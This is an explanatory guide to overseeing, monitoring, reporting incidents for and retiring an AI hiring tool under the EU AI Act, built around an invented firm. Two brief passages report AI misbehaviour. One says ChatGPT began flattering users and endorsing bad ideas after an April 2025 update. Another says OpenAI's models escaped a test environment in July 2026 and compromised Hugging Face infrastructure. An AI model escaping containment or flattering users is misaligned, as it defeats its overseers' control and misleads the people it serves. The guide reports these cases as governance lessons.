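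### Approving, supervising and stopping

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves each decision, supervises a stream of decisions, or has the power to stop the system. These arrangements differ greatly in cost and in which errors the person can catch.

Suppose the firm considers full use of the tool and wants a recruiter to approve every ranking. At three minutes each, 10,000 applications take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks for one person. That is 60% of the roughly 833 hours it would take to read them all properly without any tool, so managers will want to cut the checking time. At 30 seconds each, the job takes only 83 hours, but a recruiter can do little in 30 seconds except glance at the score and agree with it. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, also notes in Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers often have many cases and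 a tight schedule.

Monitoring the system's decisions as a whole takes less time than reviewing each one. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs, and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. For the firm, that means spending 50 hours reviewing 1,000 applications, most of them from far down the list. This is a good way to find recurring errors, such as the tool misreading two-column CVs, but it does little to protect individual applicants because each has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample.

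The power to stop the system adds almost no burden until somebody uses it, but it requires someone to notice the problem in time. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for nearly 20 minutes and its operator had become complacent. It alerted the operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Hiring is slow enough for a stop control to work, provided that somebody is also supervising the stream of decisions. The overseer must also feel free to use the control, and the EDPS recommends a formal power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

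The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. That rule has exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Even with all this, no one at the firm reads the applications that the tool ranks too low, however carefully a recruiter reviews the top of the list. Under the GDPR, people have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The firm should ask its lawyers whether that right covers these unread applicants.

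### Do people catch a system's errors?

The largest hiring experiment covered here, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had discouraging results. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. The researchers used this data to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" kind did not receive this information.

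In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. Participants were randomly assigned to work alone (460 people), with the fair AI (474) or with the generic AI (477). They earned more if the person they picked did well at the sums or returned more money.

Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because participants overruled it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians both tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

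The researchers had warned participants who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much gender and nationality had contributed to each grade. Since the warning and explanation had so little effect, a paragraph about automation bias in a manual will probably have little effect too. The setting was artificial, because the job was adding up numbers and nobody's colleagues had to work with the person chosen. Still, in 13 follow-up interviews and group workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and a real employer would probably strengthen that tendency.

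The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the same experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

Advice from a system can also make people's decisions less fair than they would have been without it. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates when they decided without AI. When a racially biased AI advised them, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

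*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a more mixed result from recruiting. On its measure of gender fairness, where a higher score is fairer, the AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. Recruiters who reviewed those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters who ignored them and searched for candidates themselves scored 0.813. Review therefore removed much of the unfairness, but the result was still slightly less fair than the recruiters' own searches. When recruiters reviewed the AI's list and then also searched for themselves, the whole process seems to have been fairer than searching without the list.

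That last result offers some support for the firm's compromise, in which half of the reading list comes from outside the tool's top ranks. But a random draw differs from a recruiter's own search, and the scores measure fairness between men and women, not whether the recruiters found good candidates.

### Measuring what a reviewer catches

The firm can test how its own recruiters compare by planting errors and counting how many they find. The EDPS recommends running such exercises regularly and recording overseers' speed and accuracy, as long as the exercises do not harm anyone or impair the overseers' work.

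An oversight test needs a clear idea of what counts as an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, starts with a description of the task and its risks. In its example, software scores recorded job interviews, and the risk is that it rates applicants as less suitable than they are, which also worries the hiring firm.

It could take 100 of last year's applications that two experienced recruiters agreed on, 50 from each group, and change the names and other identifying details. It would then attach wrong scores, so that strong applicants appear near the bottom and weak ones near the top. It would add 300 disguised applications with correct scores and spread all 400 over several months of ordinary work. Recruiters should know that tests happen, but not which applications are tests. Reviewing the applications at three minutes each takes 20 hours, and no real applicant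 can lose a job because of the test.

If the recruiters catch 60 of the 100 errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%. If they catch 36 of the 50 errors about group A but only 24 of the 50 about group B, their oversight also has a fairness problem, however thoroughly the firm has tested the tool.

Without such a test, the number of overrides is almost meaningless. Let *o* be the share of rankings that recruiters overrule, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong rankings that recruiters catch, and *f* the share of correct rankings that they overrule by mistake. Then:

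o = e × c + (1 − e) × f

and therefore

e = (o − f) ÷ (c − f)

Suppose the recruiters review all 10,000 rankings and overrule 5% of them. A manager might conclude that the tool is right 95% of the time. The table shows two teams with that same override rate. Both wrongly overrule 2% of correct rankings, but they differ in how many planted errors they catch:

| | Attentive team | Inattentive team |
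|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Rankings overruled | 500 | 500 |
| Estimated errors by the tool | 517 | 1,667 |
| Errors caught | 310 | 333 |
| Errors missed | 207 | 1,333 |

The inattentive team misses more than six times as many errors, but the difference doesn't show up in the override rate. A lower rate would be just as ambiguous, because recruiters who overrule nothing may have an excellent tool or may have stopped reading.

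The estimated catch rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the tool's real mistakes, or if there are so many that recruiters become more alert than usual. The EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate among the figures an institution could track. An institution that has time for only one should track the error detection rate.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

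Green made the best-known case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies. Green argues that the first flaw in these policies is that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide. People are poor at judging an algorithm's output and at deciding when to overrule it, so letting them override it can add errors as well as remove them.

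The second flaw follows from the first. If a rule counts human review as a safeguard, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. The public gets a false sense of security, and the vendor and the agency can avoid responsibility when the algorithm does harm. In the hiring case, the vendor could say its tool only makes suggestions, and the firm could say a recruiter made the final decision. The recruiter would get the blame, despite having had only three minutes and no way of knowing that the CV was missing a column.

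Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The paper is about governments and draws on studies from 2021 or earlier. The later experiment with 1,411 professionals suggests that the paper's first point also holds for recruiters and bankers.

Some replies accept most of this but still try to keep human oversight. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act, cites an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. It proposes using human monitors only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine article, written while the Act was still a proposal, called for mandatory tests of oversight. Article 14 as adopted does not require such tests, but it does require that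 people can "effectively" oversee the system, which gives an authority a reason to ask for evidence.

Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together* connects it with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. An applicant may want a person to listen and to answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to give applicants someone to appeal to, but it doesn't justify telling them that a recruiter checks every ranking if the recruiter has only 30 seconds for each.

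The EDPS, whose checklist builds on its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), partly agrees with Green. It warns that oversight cannot substitute for sound design. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, an institution should deal with the risks before putting it into production.

Green's critique seems right about untested oversight, which is probably most oversight. It is a less persuasive reason to remove the reviewers, since in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* human review made the AI's recommendations considerably fairer. Asking for evidence first is also practical, at least for the hiring firm, whose test takes 20 hours. The firm could set a pass mark before the test, such as catching 80% of planted errors about each group. If its recruiters catch only 60%, the firm should not count their review as a safeguard when it decides in November whether to keep the tool.

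## Monitoring, incidents, changes and retirement

Test results go out of date. The invented firm's tool could rank applicants well in June and badly by the following spring, even if nobody changes the software, because the applicants or the jobs have changed. Engineers call this drift, and it takes two forms. The inputs may change, for example, when the firm opens an office abroad and receives more CVs with foreign degrees. The same inputs may also come to mean something different, for example, when so many people hold a certificate that it no longer helps identify good applicants.

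The firm can detect a change in the inputs with monthly counts, for instance of foreign degrees. To detect a change in what the inputs mean, it needs fresh judgements of who is qualified. Under the firm's limited use of the tool, recruiters provide some of these judgements by reading a random sample of applications without seeing the scores.

### A sepsis model and a chatbot

A well-known example of failure after release is the Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used to warn staff that a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on about 38,000 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of admissions.

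*The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites these figures and describes the alerts as covering "only 18%" of admissions, but that was a lot because only about 7% of admissions involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 admissions, roughly 70 patients had sepsis. The model caught 23, missed 47 and raised about 157 false alerts, so staff had to respond to nearly eight alerts for each sepsis patient it caught.

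The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while its maker had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues did not compare the model with its own earlier results, so this gap may have existed from the first day. There is clearer evidence of drift from April 2020, when the same hospital switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising too many spurious alerts.

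In a more recent failure, ChatGPT began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas after OpenAI updated its underlying model on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good, though a few expert testers had felt something was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve the launch specifically measured flattery.

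### Writing the monitoring plan

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as the systems are in use, so a provider that only waits for complaints is not complying. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk and, where relevant, must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems.

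The provider bases this work on the monitoring plan in its technical file. The original Act required the Commission to set a template and a list of compulsory elements for the plan in a binding implementing act by February 2026. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows that the July 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance, which will include a template. Providers gain some freedom over the plan's form, but those that write it before the guidance arrives in 2027 have to guess what authorities will expect. Makers of regulated products can add the necessary elements to a monitoring plan they already have under product law.

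A usable plan names a measurement, a frequency, a baseline, a person and that person's powers. For the hiring tool, it might include these entries, all invented:

| Measurement | How often | Baseline | Who gets the alert | What that person may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group B applicants above the cutoff score | Monthly | 17% | Head of recruitment | Order a review or switch off the ranking |
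| Share of top-ranked applicants whom recruiters judge qualified | Quarterly | 68% | Head of recruitment | Return to reading at random |
| CVs that the software cannot read | Daily | 1% | Recruiter on duty | Read them by hand and call the vendor |
| Planted errors that recruiters catch | Every six months | 60% | Head of compliance | Order training or stop counting review as a safeguard |
| Complaints from applicants | Weekly | One a week | Head of compliance | Reopen an application |

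Companies tend to neglect the first and last rows. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most monitoring covers technical measures such as speed, accuracy and drift, while fairness, privacy and business impact get less attention. The paper's framework, developed with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends choosing the measurements before building the system and treating thresholds as provisional until people have used the system in real work. This is practitioners' advice, and the paper does not test whether it prevents failures.

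The vendor is responsible for the plan, but only the firm can see most of what the table covers. Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, so the vendor's contracts should require deployers to supply it.

### Setting an alarm

The first row of the table needs a limit below which somebody gets an alert. In the vendor's test, 17% of group B scored above the cutoff. The firm receives about 333 applications a month from group B, so it expects about 57 of them to score above it. Chance alone will move that number up and down, and a common rule is to react only when the rate falls more than two standard errors below the baseline. With *p* as the normal rate and *n* as the number of applicants:

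Lower limit = p − 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For one month, the lower limit is 0.17 − 2 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 333), or about 12.9%, which is 43 people. If the rate falls to 14%, the count drops from 57 people to 47, which is still above the limit, so nobody gets an alert.

Over six months the firm receives 2,000 applications from group B, and the same formula gives a limit of about 15.3%. A rate of 14% is now clearly below that limit. But by then, about 60 people from group B who would normally have passed the cutoff have missed it.

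The firm could get an earlier warning by setting the monthly limit at one standard error, at the cost of more false alarms:

| Rule | Lower limit | Chance of catching a fall to 14% | False alarms if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, one standard error | 14.9% | About 68% in the first month | About two a year |
| One month, two standard errors | 12.9% | About 26% in the first month | About one every four years |
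| Six months pooled, two standard errors | 15.3% | About 95% after six months | About one every 20 years |

Two false alarms a year may be acceptable for a single measurement. If each one leads to a review of 100 applications at five minutes each, the review takes about eight hours, whereas about ten people from group B lose their place above the cutoff with each month of delay. But a firm that watched 20 measurements with this rule would get about 36 false alarms a year, and its staff would probably start to ignore them, as doctors might with eight sepsis alerts per patient.

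A sensible compromise is to attach different actions to different limits. A monthly rate below 14.9% could trigger a review, and one below 12.9% could lead to the ranking being switched off until somebody has found the cause. The six-month check would catch smaller falls that the monthly checks miss. The monthly check is enough for a sudden collapse, since a fall to 10% would bring the rate below 12.9% in the first month about 95% of the time.

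The vendor can detect small falls much sooner by pooling its customers' results. With ten customers of the firm's size, the monthly limit is 15.7%, and a fall to 14% across all of them would almost always take the pooled result below it in the first month. The customers can send totals without revealing anyone's group. The vendor should also check each customer separately, because a bad result at one customer may not show in the pooled figure if the other nine are good.

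To find the cause of an alarm, the reviewer should first check whether group A's rate has fallen too, whether the mix of jobs has changed and whether the software is failing to read some CVs. If group A's rate is still 22%, the impact ratio has dropped from 0.77 to 0.64, and the problem is probably specific to group B.

The baseline may also be wrong. The vendor's 17% came from only 400 applicants, so the true normal rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 21%. After six months the firm could calculate a better baseline from its own 2,000 applicants, but only if recruiters' judgements confirm that the tool was working properly during those months. Otherwise the firm could be treating a faulty tool's rate as normal.

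### Reporting serious incidents

If the review finds a serious fault, the vendor may have to report it under Article 73. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
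- serious harm to property or the environment

The third is the most likely for hiring tools. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The harm can be indirect, as when software discards qualified people and the employer considers only those who remain.

The draft guidance would require reports only of breaches in this category that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale", a condition missing from the Act's definition. The European Commission wants to avoid flooding authorities with reports that need no action. But the draft doesn't say how many people count as "a large scale", so it is unclear whether the 60 who missed the cutoff would be enough, especially as they were ranked lower rather than excluded outright. The vendor would be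 wise to report the fault anyway, because an authority can more easily forgive an unnecessary report than a missing one.

The provider has to report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident, are:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
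| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is roughly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. A vendor whose tool discriminates in three countries might therefore have two days to report it instead of 15. If it does not have all the facts by then, it can send an incomplete report and fill in the rest later.

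In the hiring case, the steps would be:

1. The firm informs the vendor immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then any importer or distributor and the authority. If the vendor does not answer within 24 hours, the firm takes over the vendor's reporting duties.
2. The vendor reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened.
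3. The vendor investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It also informs the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

In the third step, a vendor that hurries to retrain the model could destroy the evidence of what happened. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later examination of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and edited log files among the alterations to consider. A safer course is to stop using the ranking, save a copy of the model and its logs, and inform the authority before starting the repair.

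The deadline for reporting an incident under Article 73 runs from when a company becomes aware of the harm. A company that doesn't compare outcomes across groups may never become aware of discrimination, so Article 73 depends heavily on companies doing the monitoring that Article 72 requires.

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by August 2025. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page that Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, updated after the 2026 amendments, still describes the guidance as a draft. According to the page, the reporting duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, or 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. The Act does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but the duty has little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

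Under Article 73, providers of medical devices, and of certain systems already subject to equivalent EU reporting laws, need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the Commission's AI Office under a separate article. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and OpenAI told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

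### When a change makes a system legally new

Repairing the tool may require a new conformity assessment. The law treats the repaired tool as a new system if the repair is a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose.

The test is harder to apply than it looks, because nearly every update affects accuracy a little. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through a retailer's tool for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. It considers the first change in this table likely to be substantial and leaves the other three open; the answers for those three are the most plausible ones under the definition:

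| Change | Is it likely to be substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also ranks its own employees for promotion, adds their attendance records and analyses video | Yes, because the purpose, data and functions all change |
| It uses the tool for all its jobs, with no new data or functions | Probably, if the vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level jobs |
| It retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of similar applications | Probably not, if the vendor planned for this and the results for each group stay within set limits |
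| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cutoff through the vendor's own settings page | Probably not within the range that the vendor tested |

CERRE suggests that official guidance should also consider changes to filters, safety thresholds and human oversight. For example, if the vendor's assessment relied on a three-minute human check of each ranking, cutting that check to 30 seconds could affect compliance even if no code changes.

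CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer that needs a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. If the vendor added a language, it would have to test CVs in that language and check that the system still works in the old ones, but it could keep the rest of its file.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some updates in advance. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out the methods for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside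 the plan remain subject to the normal rules.

The AI Act allows something similar, because changes that the original assessment foresaw are not substantial modifications. Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance. The main difference is that FDA reviewers examine a device maker's plan, whereas the vendor of a hiring tool normally assesses its own. The vendor could write a plan as broad as "we may retrain the model on any suitable data", and later retraining would then never make the system legally new. CERRE calls the breadth of the original assessment a strategic choice for the provider.

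For a system that changes often, a plan still works better than judging each update separately. A vendor that retrains every quarter would otherwise have to decide four times a year whether compliance was "affected", without any number to guide it, and it might put off useful repairs to avoid the question. The plan needs firm limits, though. For the hiring tool, they could be:

- **Permitted change:** retraining every quarter on the same kind of applications for the same kinds of office job.
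- **Test:** the new version ranks last year's applications and must place at least 300 qualified people in the top 500.
- **Fairness limit:** the share of qualified group B applicants in the top 500 may not fall more than one percentage point below that of the version first assessed.
- **Outside the plan:** new kinds of job, new kinds of data and video analysis.
- **If a test fails:** customers keep the old version.

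Comparing each update with the version first assessed is important because small losses can add up. If the plan compared each update only with the one before, six updates could each lower group B's share by half a point and all pass, despite a total loss of three points. CERRE proposes a periodic review of whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would increase compliance costs.

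Even an update that follows the plan can cause problems in other systems that use the model's output. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a model that estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second system on the ward uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alert. A planned update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system may now work worse because its makers tested it with the old estimates. The vendor should therefore warn customers before each update, and customers should check any software that uses the model's output.

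Vendors often test updates by giving them to some customers first. This is legally risky for a high-risk system, because the Act's exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Such tests have a separate legal route, which requires a registered plan and the informed consent of the people involved. A simpler option is shadow mode, as Kandikatla and Radeljić call it. The new version ranks the same applications as the old one, but recruiters never see its results, so it cannot affect anyone's chance of being hired.

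### Retiring the system

The firm's approval of the ranking tool expires on 30 November, and the tool will then be retired unless someone signs a new approval. Most systems have no expiry date, so a retirement plan should name the events that end a system's use, such as failing a requirement again after the one permitted repair, the end of vendor updates, or a change in hiring that makes the tool unnecessary.

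A deployer can stop using a system, but a provider can either withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further sales of a system in the supply chain. In a recall, the copies that customers already have are returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider that is only replacing a system with a better one can stop offering the old one and give customers time to move. If a tool that ranks people discriminates and the provider cannot repair it, withdrawal alone would leave existing customers using it, so a recall is the better choice.

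Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. It must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its EU representative. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must tell the authorities. The firm should also tell its recruiters, workers' representatives and anyone whose application is still open. Applicants the tool ranked too low may deserve a fresh review.

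Switching off the tool does not end the duty to keep records. If the vendor releases it in 2028 and retires it in 2031, the technical file must remain available until 2038. The vendor and the firm should also keep:

- a working copy of each version, so that someone can rerun a disputed application
- the logs, preferably until applicants can no longer bring a claim
- the test reports, incident reports and approvals, including the reasons for retirement
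- a record of which hiring decisions the tool influenced, so that a later model does not learn its mistakes

This does not justify keeping every CV indefinitely. Data protection law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, so each item should have a deletion date and a named person responsible for deleting it.

The firm's fallback also has to work on 1 December. Recruiters who have spent six months using a ranked list should practise working without it before the tool is switched off.

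## Systems built on general-purpose models and agents

Suppose the invented vendor pays for access to a large language model instead of training its own ranking model. For each application, it sends the model the CV and the job's criteria and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many tasks and customers can build it into many systems.

If the vendor buys a general-purpose model, it no longer needs 50,000 old applications, the right to reuse them, or labels that record whom earlier recruiters preferred. But it can't inspect the model or the data it learned from, the model was not designed for hiring, and the supplier may update it without notice. The vendor is still the provider of a high-risk system, so it is responsible for the model as part of that system.

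### Who does what at each stage

| Stage | Model supplier | Vendor | What nobody can fully do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Describes what the model can and cannot do | Decides what the tool is for and whether a language model suits it | Foresee every use of a model with no fixed purpose |
| Data | Follows a copyright policy and summarises the training content | Checks the applications it uses for testing | Show that the training data represent the firm's applicants |
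| Build | Documents how it trained the model | Writes the instructions and builds the logs and controls | Explain exactly why an application scored 62 and not 70 |
| Test | Evaluates the model in general | Tests accuracy, group differences and attacks on real applications | Cover every way of writing a CV |
| Release | Gives builders information about the model | Completes the technical file and conformity assessment | Describe both the model and its use from first-hand knowledge |
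| Operate and monitor | Maintains the model | Monitors results and looks for unannounced changes | Prove from outside that the model is the same as yesterday |
| Retire | Announces when a version will end | Tests a replacement and keeps records | Rerun an old decision once the supplier has deleted that version |

Comparing the training data with the firm's applicants is especially hard, because the supplier doesn't know the applicants and the vendor has never seen the data. A public summary of the data might show that the model learned from web pages, but probably not how many nurses' CVs were among them.

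The vendor can partly make up for this with an experiment. Suppose groups A and B are men and women. The vendor takes 500 CVs, gives each one a man's name and then a woman's, and has the model score both versions. Forty CVs pass the cutoff only with the man's name and 20 only with the woman's. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen just over 1% of the time, so the model is probably reacting to the names.

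The vendor can fix that by removing names before it sends the CVs. The experiment won't reveal bias against career breaks or particular schools unless the vendor varies those too, and it doesn't replace the firm's own comparison of qualified applicants.

Unannounced updates need a different check. The vendor could send the model the same 100 applications every night. Language models can answer the same question differently, so the vendor first has to measure the normal variation. If about three of the 100 usually end up on the other side of the cutoff, and one night 11 do, normal variation alone would produce a change that large less than once in a thousand nights.

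An update may also require the vendor to get a new conformity assessment, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification does not require the provider to have made the change itself. The vendor can reduce this risk by paying for a version that does not change, or by including the supplier's updates in its own plan for approved changes.

### What the AI Act requires of model suppliers

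Article 53 has applied since August 2025. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, a supplier of a general-purpose model must:

- document the model's training, testing and evaluation, and show this to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties
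- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training

An open-source model whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) are public is exempt from the first two duties unless it poses "systemic risk". A vendor can download such a model, run it on its own computers and keep the version fixed, but may have to find the model's limits without help.

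Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A single chip doing a thousand trillion calculations a second would need over 300 years for that. The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that its model is an exception.

Article 55 also requires these suppliers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

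### The Code of Practice and what signing it gives

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details in three chapters. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* explains that the first two chapters address all general-purpose models and the third addresses only those with systemic risk.

- **Transparency:** the supplier fills in a standard form about the model and gives builders further information they need within 14 days of a request.
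- **Copyright:** the supplier adopts a copyright policy and tries to stop the model from producing infringing content.
- **Safety and Security:** the supplier decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and tests the model against those limits. It must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The third chapter also requires the supplier to submit a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

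Signing the Code is voluntary. Until there is a harmonised standard, signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55, while other suppliers have to demonstrate it to the Commission in another way. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only an actual harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. A signatory may therefore still have to prove that it complies, and the Commission can investigate it like any other supplier.

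A supplier's signature on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is of limited use to the vendor of a hiring tool. It cannot replace any part of the tool's conformity assessment, and unfair hiring is not one of the four risks that every signatory to the third chapter must test for. The vendor should also check which chapters the supplier signed. As of January 2026, xAI had signed only the third, so it had not promised to answer requests from companies building on its models within 14 days, and Meta had signed none. Both companies must still comply with Article 53 of the EU AI Act.

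### One commitment, four responsibilities

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who manages systemic risk inside a company. A supplier could claim to have met a commitment like this by announcing that "safety is everyone's job". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, explains that suppliers must define and assign four separate responsibilities. They might do so like this, with invented job titles:

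| Responsibility | Who might have it | What that person does before a release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ownership | Head of the model team | Keeps the risk within the limit and answers for it if it is too high |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Helps the owner and checks that the tests take place |
| Oversight | Committee of the board | Questions the managers and can demand a delay |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Checks whether the whole process works and reports to the board |

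The supplier must describe in its written safety framework how it allocates responsibility for managing risk. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. A risk officer who has to borrow computing power from the model team may not get it until after the launch.

The European Commission's report describes the four responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 most in need of clarification and includes a detailed checklist for them. An outsider can check whether a company has four named people in these roles and how much they may spend. A "healthy risk culture" is much closer to a principle, so a company could claim to have one after holding a few training sessions.

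### What the vendor should get in writing

The written agreement that the vendor must have with its suppliers, under Article 25(4), covers the model too. It has to specify the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. For the hiring tool, useful clauses would be:

| What to obtain | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Test results | Dated results for the exact version the vendor uses, in each language the tool supports |
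| Known limits | A list of known failures, with new ones added within 14 days |
| Notice of changes | Ninety days' warning, with the old version available for another six months |
| Access for testing | Permission to send difficult and deliberately hostile CVs without losing the account |
| Applicants' data | No training on the CVs, and deletion after 30 days |
| Incidents | A warning within 24 hours if a fault could affect scores |

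The notice period should allow time for a proper test. Two recruiters need just over four weeks to judge 2,000 applications, so two weeks' notice would be too short.

A large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms for a vendor with 20 employees. The AI Office is allowed to recommend model contract terms, but suppliers would not have to accept them. If the supplier won't promise notice of changes or access for testing, the vendor should choose another supplier, because without that notice and access it cannot show that its tool still complies.

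Using an open-source model avoids the problem of unannounced changes, but the vendor seems to need a written agreement with a developer that may not know the vendor exists. This is because Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A licence could perhaps serve as the agreement, but most licences are unlikely to promise the help that the article requires.

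### What changes when the system can act

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as email and databases. The hiring tool would become an agent if it could also ask applicants for missing documents, book interviews and send rejections. A recruiter can still correct a wrong score after noticing it, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

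IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and updated it in May and June. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law notes that organisations remain accountable for their agents, including those they get from other parties.

FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises the framework's four areas: limiting the agent's powers from the start, requiring human approval at important points, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and helping users act responsibly. Helping users includes telling them what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026).

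In the hiring case, the controls could look like this:

| Control | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can read current applications and recruiters' calendars, but not staff files |
| Identity | It has its own account, so nobody can confuse its actions with a recruiter's |
| Approval | A recruiter approves every rejection before the agent sends it |
| Action log | Every file it opens and message it sends goes into a log that it cannot edit |
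| Spending | No more than €50 a day |
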